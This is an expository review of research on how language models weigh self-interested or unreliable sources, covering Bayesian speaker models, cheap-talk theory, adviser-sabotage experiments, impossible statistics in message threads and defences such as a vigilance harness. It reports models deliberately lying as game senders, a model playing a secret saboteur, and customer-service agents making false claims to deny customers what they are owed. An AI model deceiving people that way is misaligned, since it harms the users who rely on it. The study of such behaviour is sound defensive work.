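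A general warning can also help models resist false information. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested debates between several AI agents, adding one sentence warning that the extra information they had received might be unreliable. When all the agents had received false information, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 percentage points when the agents voted. When the information was true, the warning made no statistically clear difference. These agents could weigh the information against their own reasoning about the question, whereas a model warned about a fact it doesn't know has no other answer to fall back on.

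## Speakers with a reason to deceive

Motivational vigilance requires a listener to work out what the speaker wants and adjust for it. An incompetent speaker can err in any direction, while one with something to gain errs in the direction that benefits them, so a model warned only that a source is unreliable can't know which mistakes to expect. The small models that Guo and colleagues tested made little use of this difference, since a hint from a "malicious actor" still moved them slightly toward the suggested answer.

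### Random errors and self-serving ones

Suppose a careless mechanic and a dealer each assess the same 200 used cars, half of which have a hidden fault. The dealer knows which cars are faulty but profits from selling every car. The mechanic and the dealer each describe 120 cars correctly.

| | Mechanic | Dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cars described as sound | 60 | 99 |
| Sound cars described as faulty | 40 | 1 |
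| Faulty cars described as sound | 40 | 79 |
| Faulty cars described as faulty | 60 | 21 |
| Chance that a car is sound if the speaker calls it sound | 60% | 56% |
| Chance that a car is faulty if the speaker calls it faulty | 60% | 95% |

The dealer's praise multiplies the odds that a car is sound by only 1.25, while an admission multiplies the odds of a fault by 21. The testimony of Loi's tobacco executive deserves extra weight for the same reason, because speakers rarely make a claim against their own interest unless it is true. A buyer who distrusted everything the dealer said would ignore the admissions too, even though they are the dealer's most useful statements.

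The buyer has to identify the dealer's interest correctly, though. A dealer might criticize one car to sell a more profitable one, or admit to a scratch so that the buyer will believe praise of the engine.

### From a speaker's motives to a probability

The model by Oktar and colleagues turns this reasoning into a calculation. It builds on Rational Speech Acts, a theory in which listeners interpret a remark by asking why the speaker chose those words. A dog owner who wants to identify her pet says "my pet barks" instead of "my pet is a mammal", because the second remark would also fit an elephant. The original theory assumes that speakers want to inform their listeners, but Oktar and colleagues let speakers also pursue their own interests.

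The speaker starts by valuing each action that the listener might take:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence. At 1 she cares only about the listener, and at 0 only about herself.

She then chooses her words. She imagines a naive listener who takes her literally, and predicts what that listener would do after each thing she could say. Her probability of saying u is proportional to:

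exp(β × expected joint reward after saying u)

The number β measures how reliably she picks the message that serves her best. If it were 0, she would speak at random.

The real listener is vigilant. For each possible state of the world, he estimates how likely this speaker would have been to say what she said, then updates his beliefs with Bayes' rule. If he is unsure how benevolent she is or what she stands to gain, he averages over the possibilities.

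For example, suppose an estate agent recommends one of two houses, A or B, to a buyer who initially thinks each is equally likely to suit him better. The better house is worth 1 to him and the other 0. The agent earns a commission only on A, which is worth either 0.1 or 1 to her on the same scale. Let λ be 0.5 and β be 4, and assume the naive buyer always buys the house she recommends.

With the high commission, if B is the better house, recommending A has a joint reward of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.5. Recommending B also has a joint reward of 0.5, so she recommends A half the time. If A is better, she recommends it 98% of the time. Hearing "buy A" multiplies the odds that A is better by 0.98/0.5, or about 2, and raises the probability from 50% to 66%. With the low commission, she recommends A 90% of the time when it is better and only 14% of the time when it isn't, so the same words raise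 the probability to 86%.

| Agent's benevolence (λ) | Commission on A | Chance that A is better after "buy A" | Chance that B is better after "buy B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 or 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 86% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 66% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 96% | 98% |

A large commission on house A makes "buy A" weaker evidence that A is better and "buy B" stronger evidence that B is better. The commission hardly matters if the agent cares almost entirely about the buyer. A completely selfish agent would recommend A whichever house was better, so the buyer learns nothing from her advice and still gives each house a 50% chance of being the better one.

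In an early experiment, 77 people rated a credit card as worse than average when it was recommended by a stranger who would earn a referral bonus. They apparently suspected that a card that needed such bonuses was a bad one. The researchers' simulations had not included this possibility.

### When the speaker expects doubt

The estate agent in this model chooses her words for a naive buyer, although the actual buyer is vigilant. A shrewder agent would expect him to discount what she says. Economists study this situation as cheap talk, in which messages cost nothing to send and the receiver can't check them. According to the summary in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in 1982 that a speaker whose interests partly match the listener's can still convey information, but only in coarse categories.

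Suppose a seller knows a car's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and wants the buyer's estimate to be 10 points too high. The buyer can't take exact numbers at face value, because a seller whose car scores 50 would say 60. But the buyer can believe the seller if the only words he uses are "poor" for cars below 30 and "good" for the rest. The buyer then estimates 15 on hearing "poor" and 65 on hearing "good". A seller whose car scores exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so either word suits him equally. Sellers with worse cars prefer "poor" and those with better cars prefer "good", so none of them gains by lying.

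If the seller wanted the estimate to be 25 points too high, no dividing line would work and his words would carry no information, which economists call babbling. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) notes that human receivers often depart from the theory. Some trust messages too much even though they know the sender's incentives, and others are too cautious.

In both cheap talk theory and Oktar and colleagues' model, a message is less informative when the speaker's interests are further from the listener's. The two differ in how far ahead the speaker thinks. An advertiser who can test many versions of a text on a language model before publishing may be closer to the shrewd seller than to the estate agent.

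### How well the model describes people

The same researchers tested their model on 626 American adults in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025). Each participant judged a recommendation for a credit card, a house or a medicine. The credit card recommendation had 16 versions, which combined four speakers (a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner) with four bonuses the speaker would earn if the participant signed up ($0, $10, $100 or $1,000). Participants also rated how much each speaker cared about them and how attractive each bonus was, and the researchers entered these ratings into the model.

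The average judgments correlated with the Bayesian model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. But a much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from her benevolence, did about as well. It explained 31.9% of the variation in the judgments, compared with 31.7% for the Bayesian model.

A second experiment, with 555 adults, separated the Bayesian model from the subtraction rule by having the speaker and the participant share the payoffs. They would split the referral bonus, for example, so a larger bonus was good for both. People now trusted the recommendation more when the bonus was larger, as the Bayesian model predicted. The Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the average judgments, compared with between −0.21 and −0.59 for the subtraction rule's. The researchers had explained the shared payoffs beforehand and excluded 83 people who didn't understand them.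 The result therefore shows that people can reason about shared interests once they understand them, which is easier than noticing them unprompted.

### Language models in the same experiments

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, adapted such experiments for language models. In the first, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played a game against a copy of itself in which the players had to say how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contained. The first player saw 20 easier pictures, and the second saw 20 harder ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player either received a number from the first player as advice or "spied" on the first player's real answer, and could then change its guess.

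Both models moved further toward a spied answer than toward advice, and further when the two players shared the winnings than when they competed. People show the same pattern, though the difference is small. They moved 34% of the way toward advice and 37% toward spied answers. The prompt made the task fairly easy by stating that advice didn't have to be honest and that spying always revealed the real guess.

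When the models wrote out their reasoning first, they moved more than 60% of the way in three of four cases, which Wu and colleagues see as excessive trust. Some of that trust may have been sensible, because the first player had an easier picture and the second player's first guesses were right less than half the time. Moving that far toward a competitor's advice would be harder to justify.

The second experiment gave ten language models the 16 combinations of speaker and incentive, again for a credit card, a house and a medicine. In separate conversations, the models rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how valuable each incentive was to the speaker. The researchers entered these ratings into the Bayesian model and compared its predictions with the language models' judgments.

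| Model | Correlation with the Bayesian model | Correlation with people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
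| Gemma 3-4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models without built-in reasoning did best. The three reasoning models did worse, but this is weak evidence against reasoning. Wu and colleagues limited them to 750 tokens of output (a few hundred words), which may have cut their reasoning short. The reasoning models were also run only 10 times per condition, compared with 40 for most of the others.

### Sponsored videos

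A vignette that states the speaker's bonus in dollars makes the motive easy to notice. In the third experiment, the researchers used 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and replaced the brand names with general descriptions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the quality of each product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers.

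Correlations with the Bayesian model fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The increase was statistically significant in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Correlations also varied with transcript length. In one version of the GPT-4o test with the added sentence, the correlation was 0.39 on the shortest quarter of the transcripts and about zero on the longest quarter.

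### A consistent listener can still be gullible

These correlations show whether a model's judgments agree with its own ratings of the speaker, and the ratings may be wrong. A model that rated a con artist as well-meaning and then accepted everything he said would score well.

The measure can also mislead in the other direction, as DeepSeek-R1's results show. Its correlation was 0.79 when it was deciding for itself and −0.14 when it was advising a user. Wu and colleagues describe the −0.14 as complete insensitivity to trustworthiness and incentives, but the model's judgments in that role still correlated with people's at 0.45. When the researchers used its trust and incentive ratings in the Bayesian model, the predictions correlated with people's judgments at only 0.16. Much of the problem may therefore be in the ratings.

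A correlation also doesn't measure how much a model discounts a speaker's testimony. Suppose one model rates a card at 80, 79, 78 and 77 as the speaker's bonus rises, and another rates it at 80, 60, 40 and 20. Both have the same correlation with the predictions, although the first model's ratings barely change. The models also judged all 16 speakers in a single conversation in which only the speaker and the bonus changed, which hinted at what the experiment was about.

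A high score also doesn't show that a language model reasons about why the speaker chose her words, because the subtraction rule fits people's judgments in these vignettes as well as the Bayesian model does. The shared-bonus version would distinguish the subtraction rule from the Bayesian model, but Wu and colleagues didn't use it.

The low scores on adverts are ambiguous for a different reason. Every channel was being paid, so the speakers' motives may have varied little between videos, even though the products differed a lot. A model that rated a product highly because the transcript described useful features would lower the correlation without necessarily being fooled. Nobody measured how good the products were. A better test would check whether the listener reaches the right answer.

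### Games in which the sender profits from errors

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) sets up such a test as a game between two models. The sender is given 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and gains if the receiver overestimates some of them. Half of the facts are checkable, but the receiver can make only a limited number of checks, and each one lowers its payoff. It then estimates all the facts. Both models are given the rules, including what the sender gains, and the sender is penalized if it is caught lying about a checkable fact.

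Five models played both roles. These are the receivers' results in the 12-fact version, averaged over all senders:

| Receiver | Accuracy of estimates | Spent on checks | Final payoff | Claims it rejected | True claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
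| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 0.42 | 0.05 |

The last two columns weight each claim by its importance.

GPT-4.1-mini, the only one of the five receivers without built-in reasoning, came last in Mahmud and colleagues' experiment because it spent more than twice as much on checks as any other model. The payoff is accuracy minus spending, and all five models estimated the facts about equally well. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1-mini performed extremely poorly, but the final ranking reflects differences in spending more than differences in how easily the models were deceived. The other models did, however, reach the same accuracy with fewer checks.

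About 40% of the claims GPT-5-mini rejected were true, compared with about 12% for GPT-4.1-mini. Information that the sender profits from exaggeration can easily make a receiver reject too many true claims.

The researchers also varied how much the receiver could check, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver. When lies carried no penalty and the receiver could check nothing, as in cheap talk, Grok lied far more and GPT-5-mini's estimates were least accurate. When the receiver could see the truth about anything the sender mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying but left out unfavorable facts, and GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate. Economic theory predicts the direction of both results.

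### Advisers with a hidden aim

The receivers in that game knew what the sender wanted. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) hid the motive and tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The models had to find a safe download among real malware sites, choose the best of several online listings that included a real scam, or pick which of four code changes fixed a security hole. GPT-5 played an outside adviser who knew the right answer and was secretly either helping or sabotaging them.

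Without advice, the six models solved 67% to 74% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised the average by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the download tasks but only 10 on the code tasks. There were only four download tasks, so that figure is rough.

When asked, the models could tell malicious advice from helpful advice. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions that malicious advisers recommended at −0.47 on average, and those that helpful advisers recommended at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues infer that the models trust advisers naively. Listening to a stranger can be reasonable, since by these averages it is worthwhile whenever more than about two-thirds of advisers are helpful. But the models' own ratings were a better guide than the average stranger's honesty, and the models made too little use of them.

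The researchers tried two remedies. One was a sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a "vigilance harness", software that asks the model three separate questions: which action the adviser wants, how good that action is, and what the model would do unadvised. The model doesn't see the adviser's message when it answers the last two. The table compares each arrangement with no advice at all, in percentage points:

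| | Malicious advice | Helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | −40.6 | +19.9 |
| Warning | −22.5 | +4.3 |
| Vigilance harness | −4.2 | +2.7 |

The harness removes nearly all of the harm from advice and nearly all of the benefit, mostly by having the model work alone. It starts with a score of 0.5 for the adviser's usefulness, and when the adviser and the model disagree, it follows the adviser only if that score exceeds the model's own success rate. In a task with a single decision, a positive rating of v raises the score to 0.5 + 0.25v². A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone would therefore follow only advice that it rated above 0.89, but the average rating for helpful advice was 0.54. Working alone is a good arrangement when malicious advisers are common, but it wastes helpful advice when they are rare.

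### Disclosed interests

Speakers sometimes reveal their interests, though seldom as plainly as in a vignette. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) uses workplace messages, written for its experiments, in which an analyst estimates how many customers a company keeps. Some versions add the remark "Same model I built when I sourced them," which implies that the analyst brought in the deal and would look good if the company did well. In others, the analyst mentions having turned the company down a year earlier, which is a reason to report bad news. The reader has to infer both the interest and its direction.

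Disclosure can also change what speakers report. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) analyses this for panels of experts. Once the public knows that an expert has a conflict of interest, it discounts a report that fits the bias, but it also excuses the expert, because the bias was expected. The expert then has less to lose by giving a biased report. The paper's remedy is to publish how many panel members lean each way without naming them. For any given set of reports, this tells outsiders as much about the question at issue as the names would.

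Even when a speaker's incentive is fully disclosed, a listener cannot be sure the speaker will act on it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents whose company would prefer to deny customers something it owed them. The researchers first confirmed that each agent knew what the customer was entitled to. The rate of false claims varied substantially between model families and types of business. In Oktar and colleagues' terms, the speakers had similar incentives but different values of λ, so a listener needs to estimate both the incentive and λ.

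### Judging statements true by default

Lie-detection experiments test whether a listener becomes suspicious at all. Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe statements until something makes them suspicious. The resulting tendency to judge statements true, whether or not they are, is called truth bias. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) lists hidden goals, inconsistencies and warnings from others as typical triggers of suspicion.

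Language models also have a truth bias. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock found truth-bias rates of 67% to 99% in early models. In later tests the paper describes, reasoning models averaged 59.3% and other models 71.0%, though the difference wasn't consistent.

A model that calls fewer messages truthful isn't necessarily better at detecting deception. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), small models leaned toward "truthful" under a simple prompt and toward "deceptive" when asked to reason step by step. Larger models leaned toward "truthful" under every prompt and were not notably more accurate. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3 summaries of different theories of deception. A summary of truth-default theory generally made them call more messages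 truthful, while a summary of a theory about checkable details made them call more messages deceptive in four of five collections.

As Michaelian's argument implies, truth bias works well where most people are honest. A judge who accepts 85% of true statements and 65% of lies is right 60% of the time in a test where half the statements are lies, and 82.5% of the time where 95% of statements are true. A suspicious judge who accepts 35% of true statements and 15% of lies is also right 60% of the time in the test, but only 37.5% of the time among the mostly honest speakers.

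A model that accepts a salesman's claims as readily as a friend's lacks motivational vigilance, even if it accepts about the right proportion of claims overall. A lie-detection test can reveal this only if it varies what the speaker stands to gain.

Liars can also fool a listener that relies on wording alone. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and a language model rewrote statements to fool automated lie detectors. Truth-default theory predicts that hiding a lie should be easier than making a true statement look false, because the attacker only has to remove whatever triggers suspicion. People did about equally well at both (52.7% and 52.2% success). The language model changed more of each statement, which the researchers think helped it remove the triggers and exploit the detectors' truth bias. Rewriting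 a lie can remove its suspicious wording, but it doesn't change the speaker's reason for telling it.

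## Noticing a fault and discounting the source

A model can recognize a reason to doubt a speaker without using it. It recognizes the reason if it can identify it when asked, and uses the reason if it changes its answer as a result. In the experiments by Robinson and colleagues, models often took actions that malicious advisers recommended, even though they rated those actions as poor when asked about them. Experimenters can measure recognition with a direct question. They can measure use by adding or removing the reason, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the answer changes. If a model expresses doubt in its reasoning, that is evidence only of recognition.

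### Impossible statistics in a workplace thread

Pradhan and Goley asked models to estimate a number from a message thread in which four sources disagreed about it. In the venture-capital version, an investment team wants to know a company's customer retention rate. A senior partner offers a personal impression, colleagues pass on figures from a bank and from another company, and the team's analyst reports 75%. Two other versions were about the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease.

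The analyst's message came in six forms:

- the estimate alone
- the estimate with a suitable method, based on 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts
- the same method with a valid 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%
- the same method with an impossible interval of 74.97% to 75.03%
- a method that didn't suit the question, with or without statistics

A simple calculation for 2,400 accounts gives an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval 0.06 points wide would take about eight million accounts.

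The researchers measured the analyst's influence with a version of the weight of advice that starts from the average of the other three sources. If the others average 46% and the analyst says 75%, an estimate of 60.5%, halfway between them, scores 0.5. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, giving a suitable method and valid statistics raised this score by an average of 0.445 compared with giving the estimate alone. Adding impossible statistics to the method increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Unsuitable methods increased it very little, though those messages also contained less information about the data.

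The 74% is an average over three subjects that gave very different results. The next table shows how much of the total influence of the four sources came from the analyst, where 25% would be an equal share:

| Model | Venture capital: method alone | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Marketing: method alone | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
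| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 77% | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 67% | 72% | 76% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 35% | 65% | 51% | 65% | 92% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 58% | 76% | 79% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 52% | 56% | 58% |

In the venture-capital threads, Opus and Sonnet gave the impossible interval no credit, and GPT-5.4 gave it almost none. Pradhan and Goley argue that a rational reader should treat impossible statistics as no better than no statistics, and these three models did so on this subject. In the marketing and public-health threads, the analyst influenced every model at least as much with impossible statistics as with valid ones.

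### Which flaws the models could recognize

The researchers measured recognition by showing each model the analyst's claim alone and asking it to review the statistics. A second model judged whether the review named the specific flaw. The table compares how often the reviews named the flaw with how often the models questioned the same statistics in their reasoning about the thread. GPT-5.4's reasoning wasn't available.

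| Model | Venture capital: alone | In thread | Marketing: alone | In thread | Public health: alone | In thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 15% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 29% | 7% | 2% | 97% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 24% | 0% | 1% | 84% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95% | 16% | 1% | 5% | 93% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 97% | 12% | 0% | 1% | 75% | 1% |
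| GPT-5.4 | 100% | n/a | 23% | n/a | 20% | n/a |

The marketing results mostly show that models lacked the relevant knowledge. The analyst had compared 14 regions, which can be divided into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways. A permutation test compares the actual result with the result of every possible division, so it can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or 0.00029, but the analyst reported 0.00003. Models that didn't notice this problem when reviewing the claim could hardly act on it in a thread.

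The marketing figure may not be impossible either. The message never says that the analyst used a permutation test, and other common tests have no such minimum p-value. In the version where the campaign earned back 4.2 times its cost, a t-test across the 14 regions, based on the analyst's confidence interval, would give a p-value of about 0.00004 against breaking even, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted 0.00003.

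The public health case gives the best evidence that the models didn't use their ability to detect faults. The analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between wastewater measurements and clinical data, compared with 0.71 in the valid version. Five of the six models usually objected to 0.97 in a review but almost never questioned it in the thread. Calling this value "impossible" is again too strong, because although Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such data at about 0.75, they cite a published correlation of 0.87.

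The review scores probably overstate how well the models recognize flaws. When asked to look for statistical issues, all six models criticized every claim, including the valid ones. A reviewer that lists many objections will often include the right one, even if it can't tell a sound claim from a flawed one.

### Questioning a number and keeping it

Even when the models questioned the impossible statistics in a thread, they often still endorsed the analyst. They did so in 48% to 77% of these cases in venture capital, depending on the model, and in 84% to 96% in marketing. In one thread, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous available and answered 75%. OLMo suspected p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives an impressive result) and then adopted the analyst's figure exactly. These endorsement rates are rough because another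 model labelled the reasoning. In a check of 100 cases, that model found questioning in 21 and a human annotator found it in 24, but they both found it in only 13.

Keeping the estimate can be reasonable, because an impossible interval doesn't show what went wrong. If the analyst used the wrong formula for the interval, the 75% still rests on 2,400 accounts, while the rival figures come from an impression and two second-hand reports. If the analyst invented the statistics, the 75% deserves no more trust than an unsupported claim. A reader who can't rule out either explanation should trust the analyst less than if the message had described the method and left out the interval, but more than if it had given only a number.

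Opus came close to noticing the fault and discounting the source when the researchers asked which source was most credible rather than for an estimate. In the venture-capital threads, it chose the analyst 5% of the time when the analyst gave only a number, 94% when the analyst gave a method, and 52% when the method came with an impossible interval. But adding the impossible interval did not change the analyst's share of influence on Opus's estimates.

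Remarks that hinted at a conflict of interest made even less difference, changing the analyst's influence by only 0.018 on average. But some of these remarks could also be read as evidence of a good track record. The epidemiologist, for example, mentions that the same model predicted a surge two weeks before the state's own surveillance did.

### What internal activity adds

Pradhan and Goley also looked for signs of the flaw inside Qwen and OLMo. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to separate valid from impossible statistics in one subject, then tested it on another. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When the models read the claim alone, the probe scored 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo, but when they read threads, it scored 0.52 and 0.56. A similar probe for unsuitable methods scored 0.83 and 0.92 in threads. The researchers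 conclude that the thread suppresses the models' signal that the numbers are invalid.

The probe results don't establish this. Under the scoring behind the 0.87 and 0.88 figures, a probe counts as successful even if it ranks the claims in a new subject backwards, and a probe trained on public health ranked the venture-capital claims in exactly the wrong order. Such a probe has found some difference between the texts, perhaps in the form of the numbers, but not a general sign that a statistic is impossible. A probe trained and tested on venture-capital threads scored 0.995 in OLMo, so the thread hadn't erased the difference between the two intervals there. But that probe could be detecting a difference in the digits, even if OLMo doesn't represent the interval as impossible.

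The researchers then used causal tracing to find which parts of the text drove Qwen's estimate. They scrambled the network's representation of the analyst's message, then restored the normal activity one layer at a time to see where the original answer came back. Restoring the message had the most effect in the earlier layers. The effect followed almost the same curve across layers for valid and impossible statistics, with no sign of a correction for the impossible ones. When other sources agreed with the analyst, the wording of the message hardly mattered.

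The tracing followed only the first digit of an estimate that Qwen gave without reasoning, so it can't show why a model that has just called an interval suspicious goes on to rely on it. The four models that could run with or without reasoning showed the same weakness both ways, so reasoning isn't the cause.

### Checking only when stuck

A model may be more likely to check a claim when it can't use the claim to produce an answer. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added invented facts to arithmetic problems that gave no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When it began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model calculated a total of $42 without comment. Neither fact was in the problem, but only the price made an answer possible. Gemma-4-26B, the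 largest of the four models tested, called the question unanswerable 91% of the time when the added fact was a useless one about a person in the problem, and 79% of the time when the fact was usable. For the much smaller Gemma-4-E2B, the figures were 85% and 55%.

As Madiraju acknowledges, this may only be task acceptance, since users are entitled to say "suppose the price is $3". Task acceptance explains his second test less well. He changed a value in the middle of a worked solution so that it contradicted the problem. Gemma-4-E2B then reached the right answer 22.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% when he deleted the value. The model had to work out a missing value again, but it could continue from a wrong one. An impossible confidence interval doesn't stop a model from giving an estimate either, which may be why models seldom examine it in a thread.

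### Swapping two sources' records

Noticing an invalid statistic takes some skill. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) used a reason for doubt that almost any capable model can recognize, which is that one source has been wrong more often than the other. In each of their 500 fictional scenarios, two sources disagree about, for example, whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. The prompt also gives the results of eight earlier reports from each source, checked against a trusted record. One source was right seven times and the other four. The researchers then swapped the two histories and changed nothing else.

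Each model was asked, in separate conversations, which source had the better record and which location had better support. The swap effect is the change in how often a model picks a location when that location's source goes from the worse record to the better one. If a model picks the lower cabinet 20% of the time before the swap and 75% after it, the effect is 55 percentage points.

These are the results for nine of the 13 models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last two columns show how far other changes to the evidence moved their choices:

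| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping histories | Effect of event time | Effect of separate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 32.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 69.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | 55.0 |
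| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 18.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | 0.7 |

Event time means whether a report described the situation before or after an earlier trusted record. Separate evidence means that the reports came from different original observations rather than a shared one. The other four models, all small, identified the better source at most 76% of the time, so their weak response to the swap is little evidence that they recognize the better source but fail to use that knowledge.

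GPT-5.4's answers hardly changed with the sources' records but changed a lot when reports had separate origins, so a model can use one reason for doubt and neglect another. Some of the differences between models may come from the test settings. Zhang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the Qwen models and used the providers' own settings for the commercial ones. Every model had to reply with a single letter. Comparing two records takes one step, but choosing a location means combining the records with the rest of the evidence, which is harder without writing anything down.

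The Qwen models also knew the records less well than one would infer from the 99% figure. Qwen3.8-27B got both sources' counts exactly right in only 36% of cases. When the two records were equal, it almost never said so.

### Can it be reasonable to ignore a record?

If the two reports were the only evidence, a model should always choose the location given by the source with the better record. A source that is right seven times out of eight multiplies the odds of its location by 7, while one that is right four times out of eight on a two-way question leaves the odds unchanged. The better source's location would therefore have a probability of 87.5%, and a model that always chose the more likely location would have a swap effect of 100 points, as GPT-6 Sol did.

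But Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these disputed cases, and there was other evidence. A trusted record gave the binder's location at 10:00, the question was about 14:00, and binders often stay where they are. Suppose a model thinks there is a 90% chance that the binder hasn't moved, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the better source says it has moved, the odds that it is still in place fall to 9 to 7, so the model should stay with the original location. It should do the same after the swap, so a swap effect of zero would be correct. The disputed reports also identified the object only partly. For example, a photograph might show just part of a label. Either report might therefore have been about something else, which makes the sources' records matter less.

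Event time can't explain why a model ignored the histories, because the researchers kept the timing fixed during the swap. GPT-6 Sol responded almost completely to both event time and history, which shows that a model can use each when it is relevant. Qwen3.5-27B also changed its choices by 44 points depending on which report came first in the text, which reliance on the trusted record would not explain. Such reliance is a more plausible explanation for Qwen3.8-27B, whose choices changed by only 8 points with the order. To test it, researchers could remove the 10:00 record and see whether the model starts to use the histories.

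### Prompts that ask for more care

Pradhan and Goley tried three additions to the instructions. Asking models to evaluate all the sources critically had little effect. Asking them to verify that each source's statistics were consistent reduced the influence of the impossible ones in some models, but usually reduced that of valid ones about as much. Opus was the exception, losing 0.24 of its trust in the impossible statistics and only 0.05 in the valid ones. The third addition was a checklist that named the exact kinds of flaw in the experiment. The table shows the analyst's influence, on the scale where 1 means that the model adopted the analyst's figure:

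| Model | Impossible statistics, before → with checklist | Valid statistics, before → with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 |

The checklist improved the models' judgment, because the gap between their trust in valid statistics and their trust in impossible ones grew in all six models. But every model that trusted the impossible statistics less also trusted honest analysts' valid ones less, which the researchers call blanket skepticism. That term fits Sonnet fairly well, though GPT-5.4 lost very little trust in the valid statistics. The checklist has limited practical value because its writer has to know in advance which flaws to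 expect.

Zhang and colleagues had more success on their task with two of the three Qwen models they tried. They inserted extra text just before the question and measured the effect of swapping the histories, this time over all 500 scenarios:

| Text inserted before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
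| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
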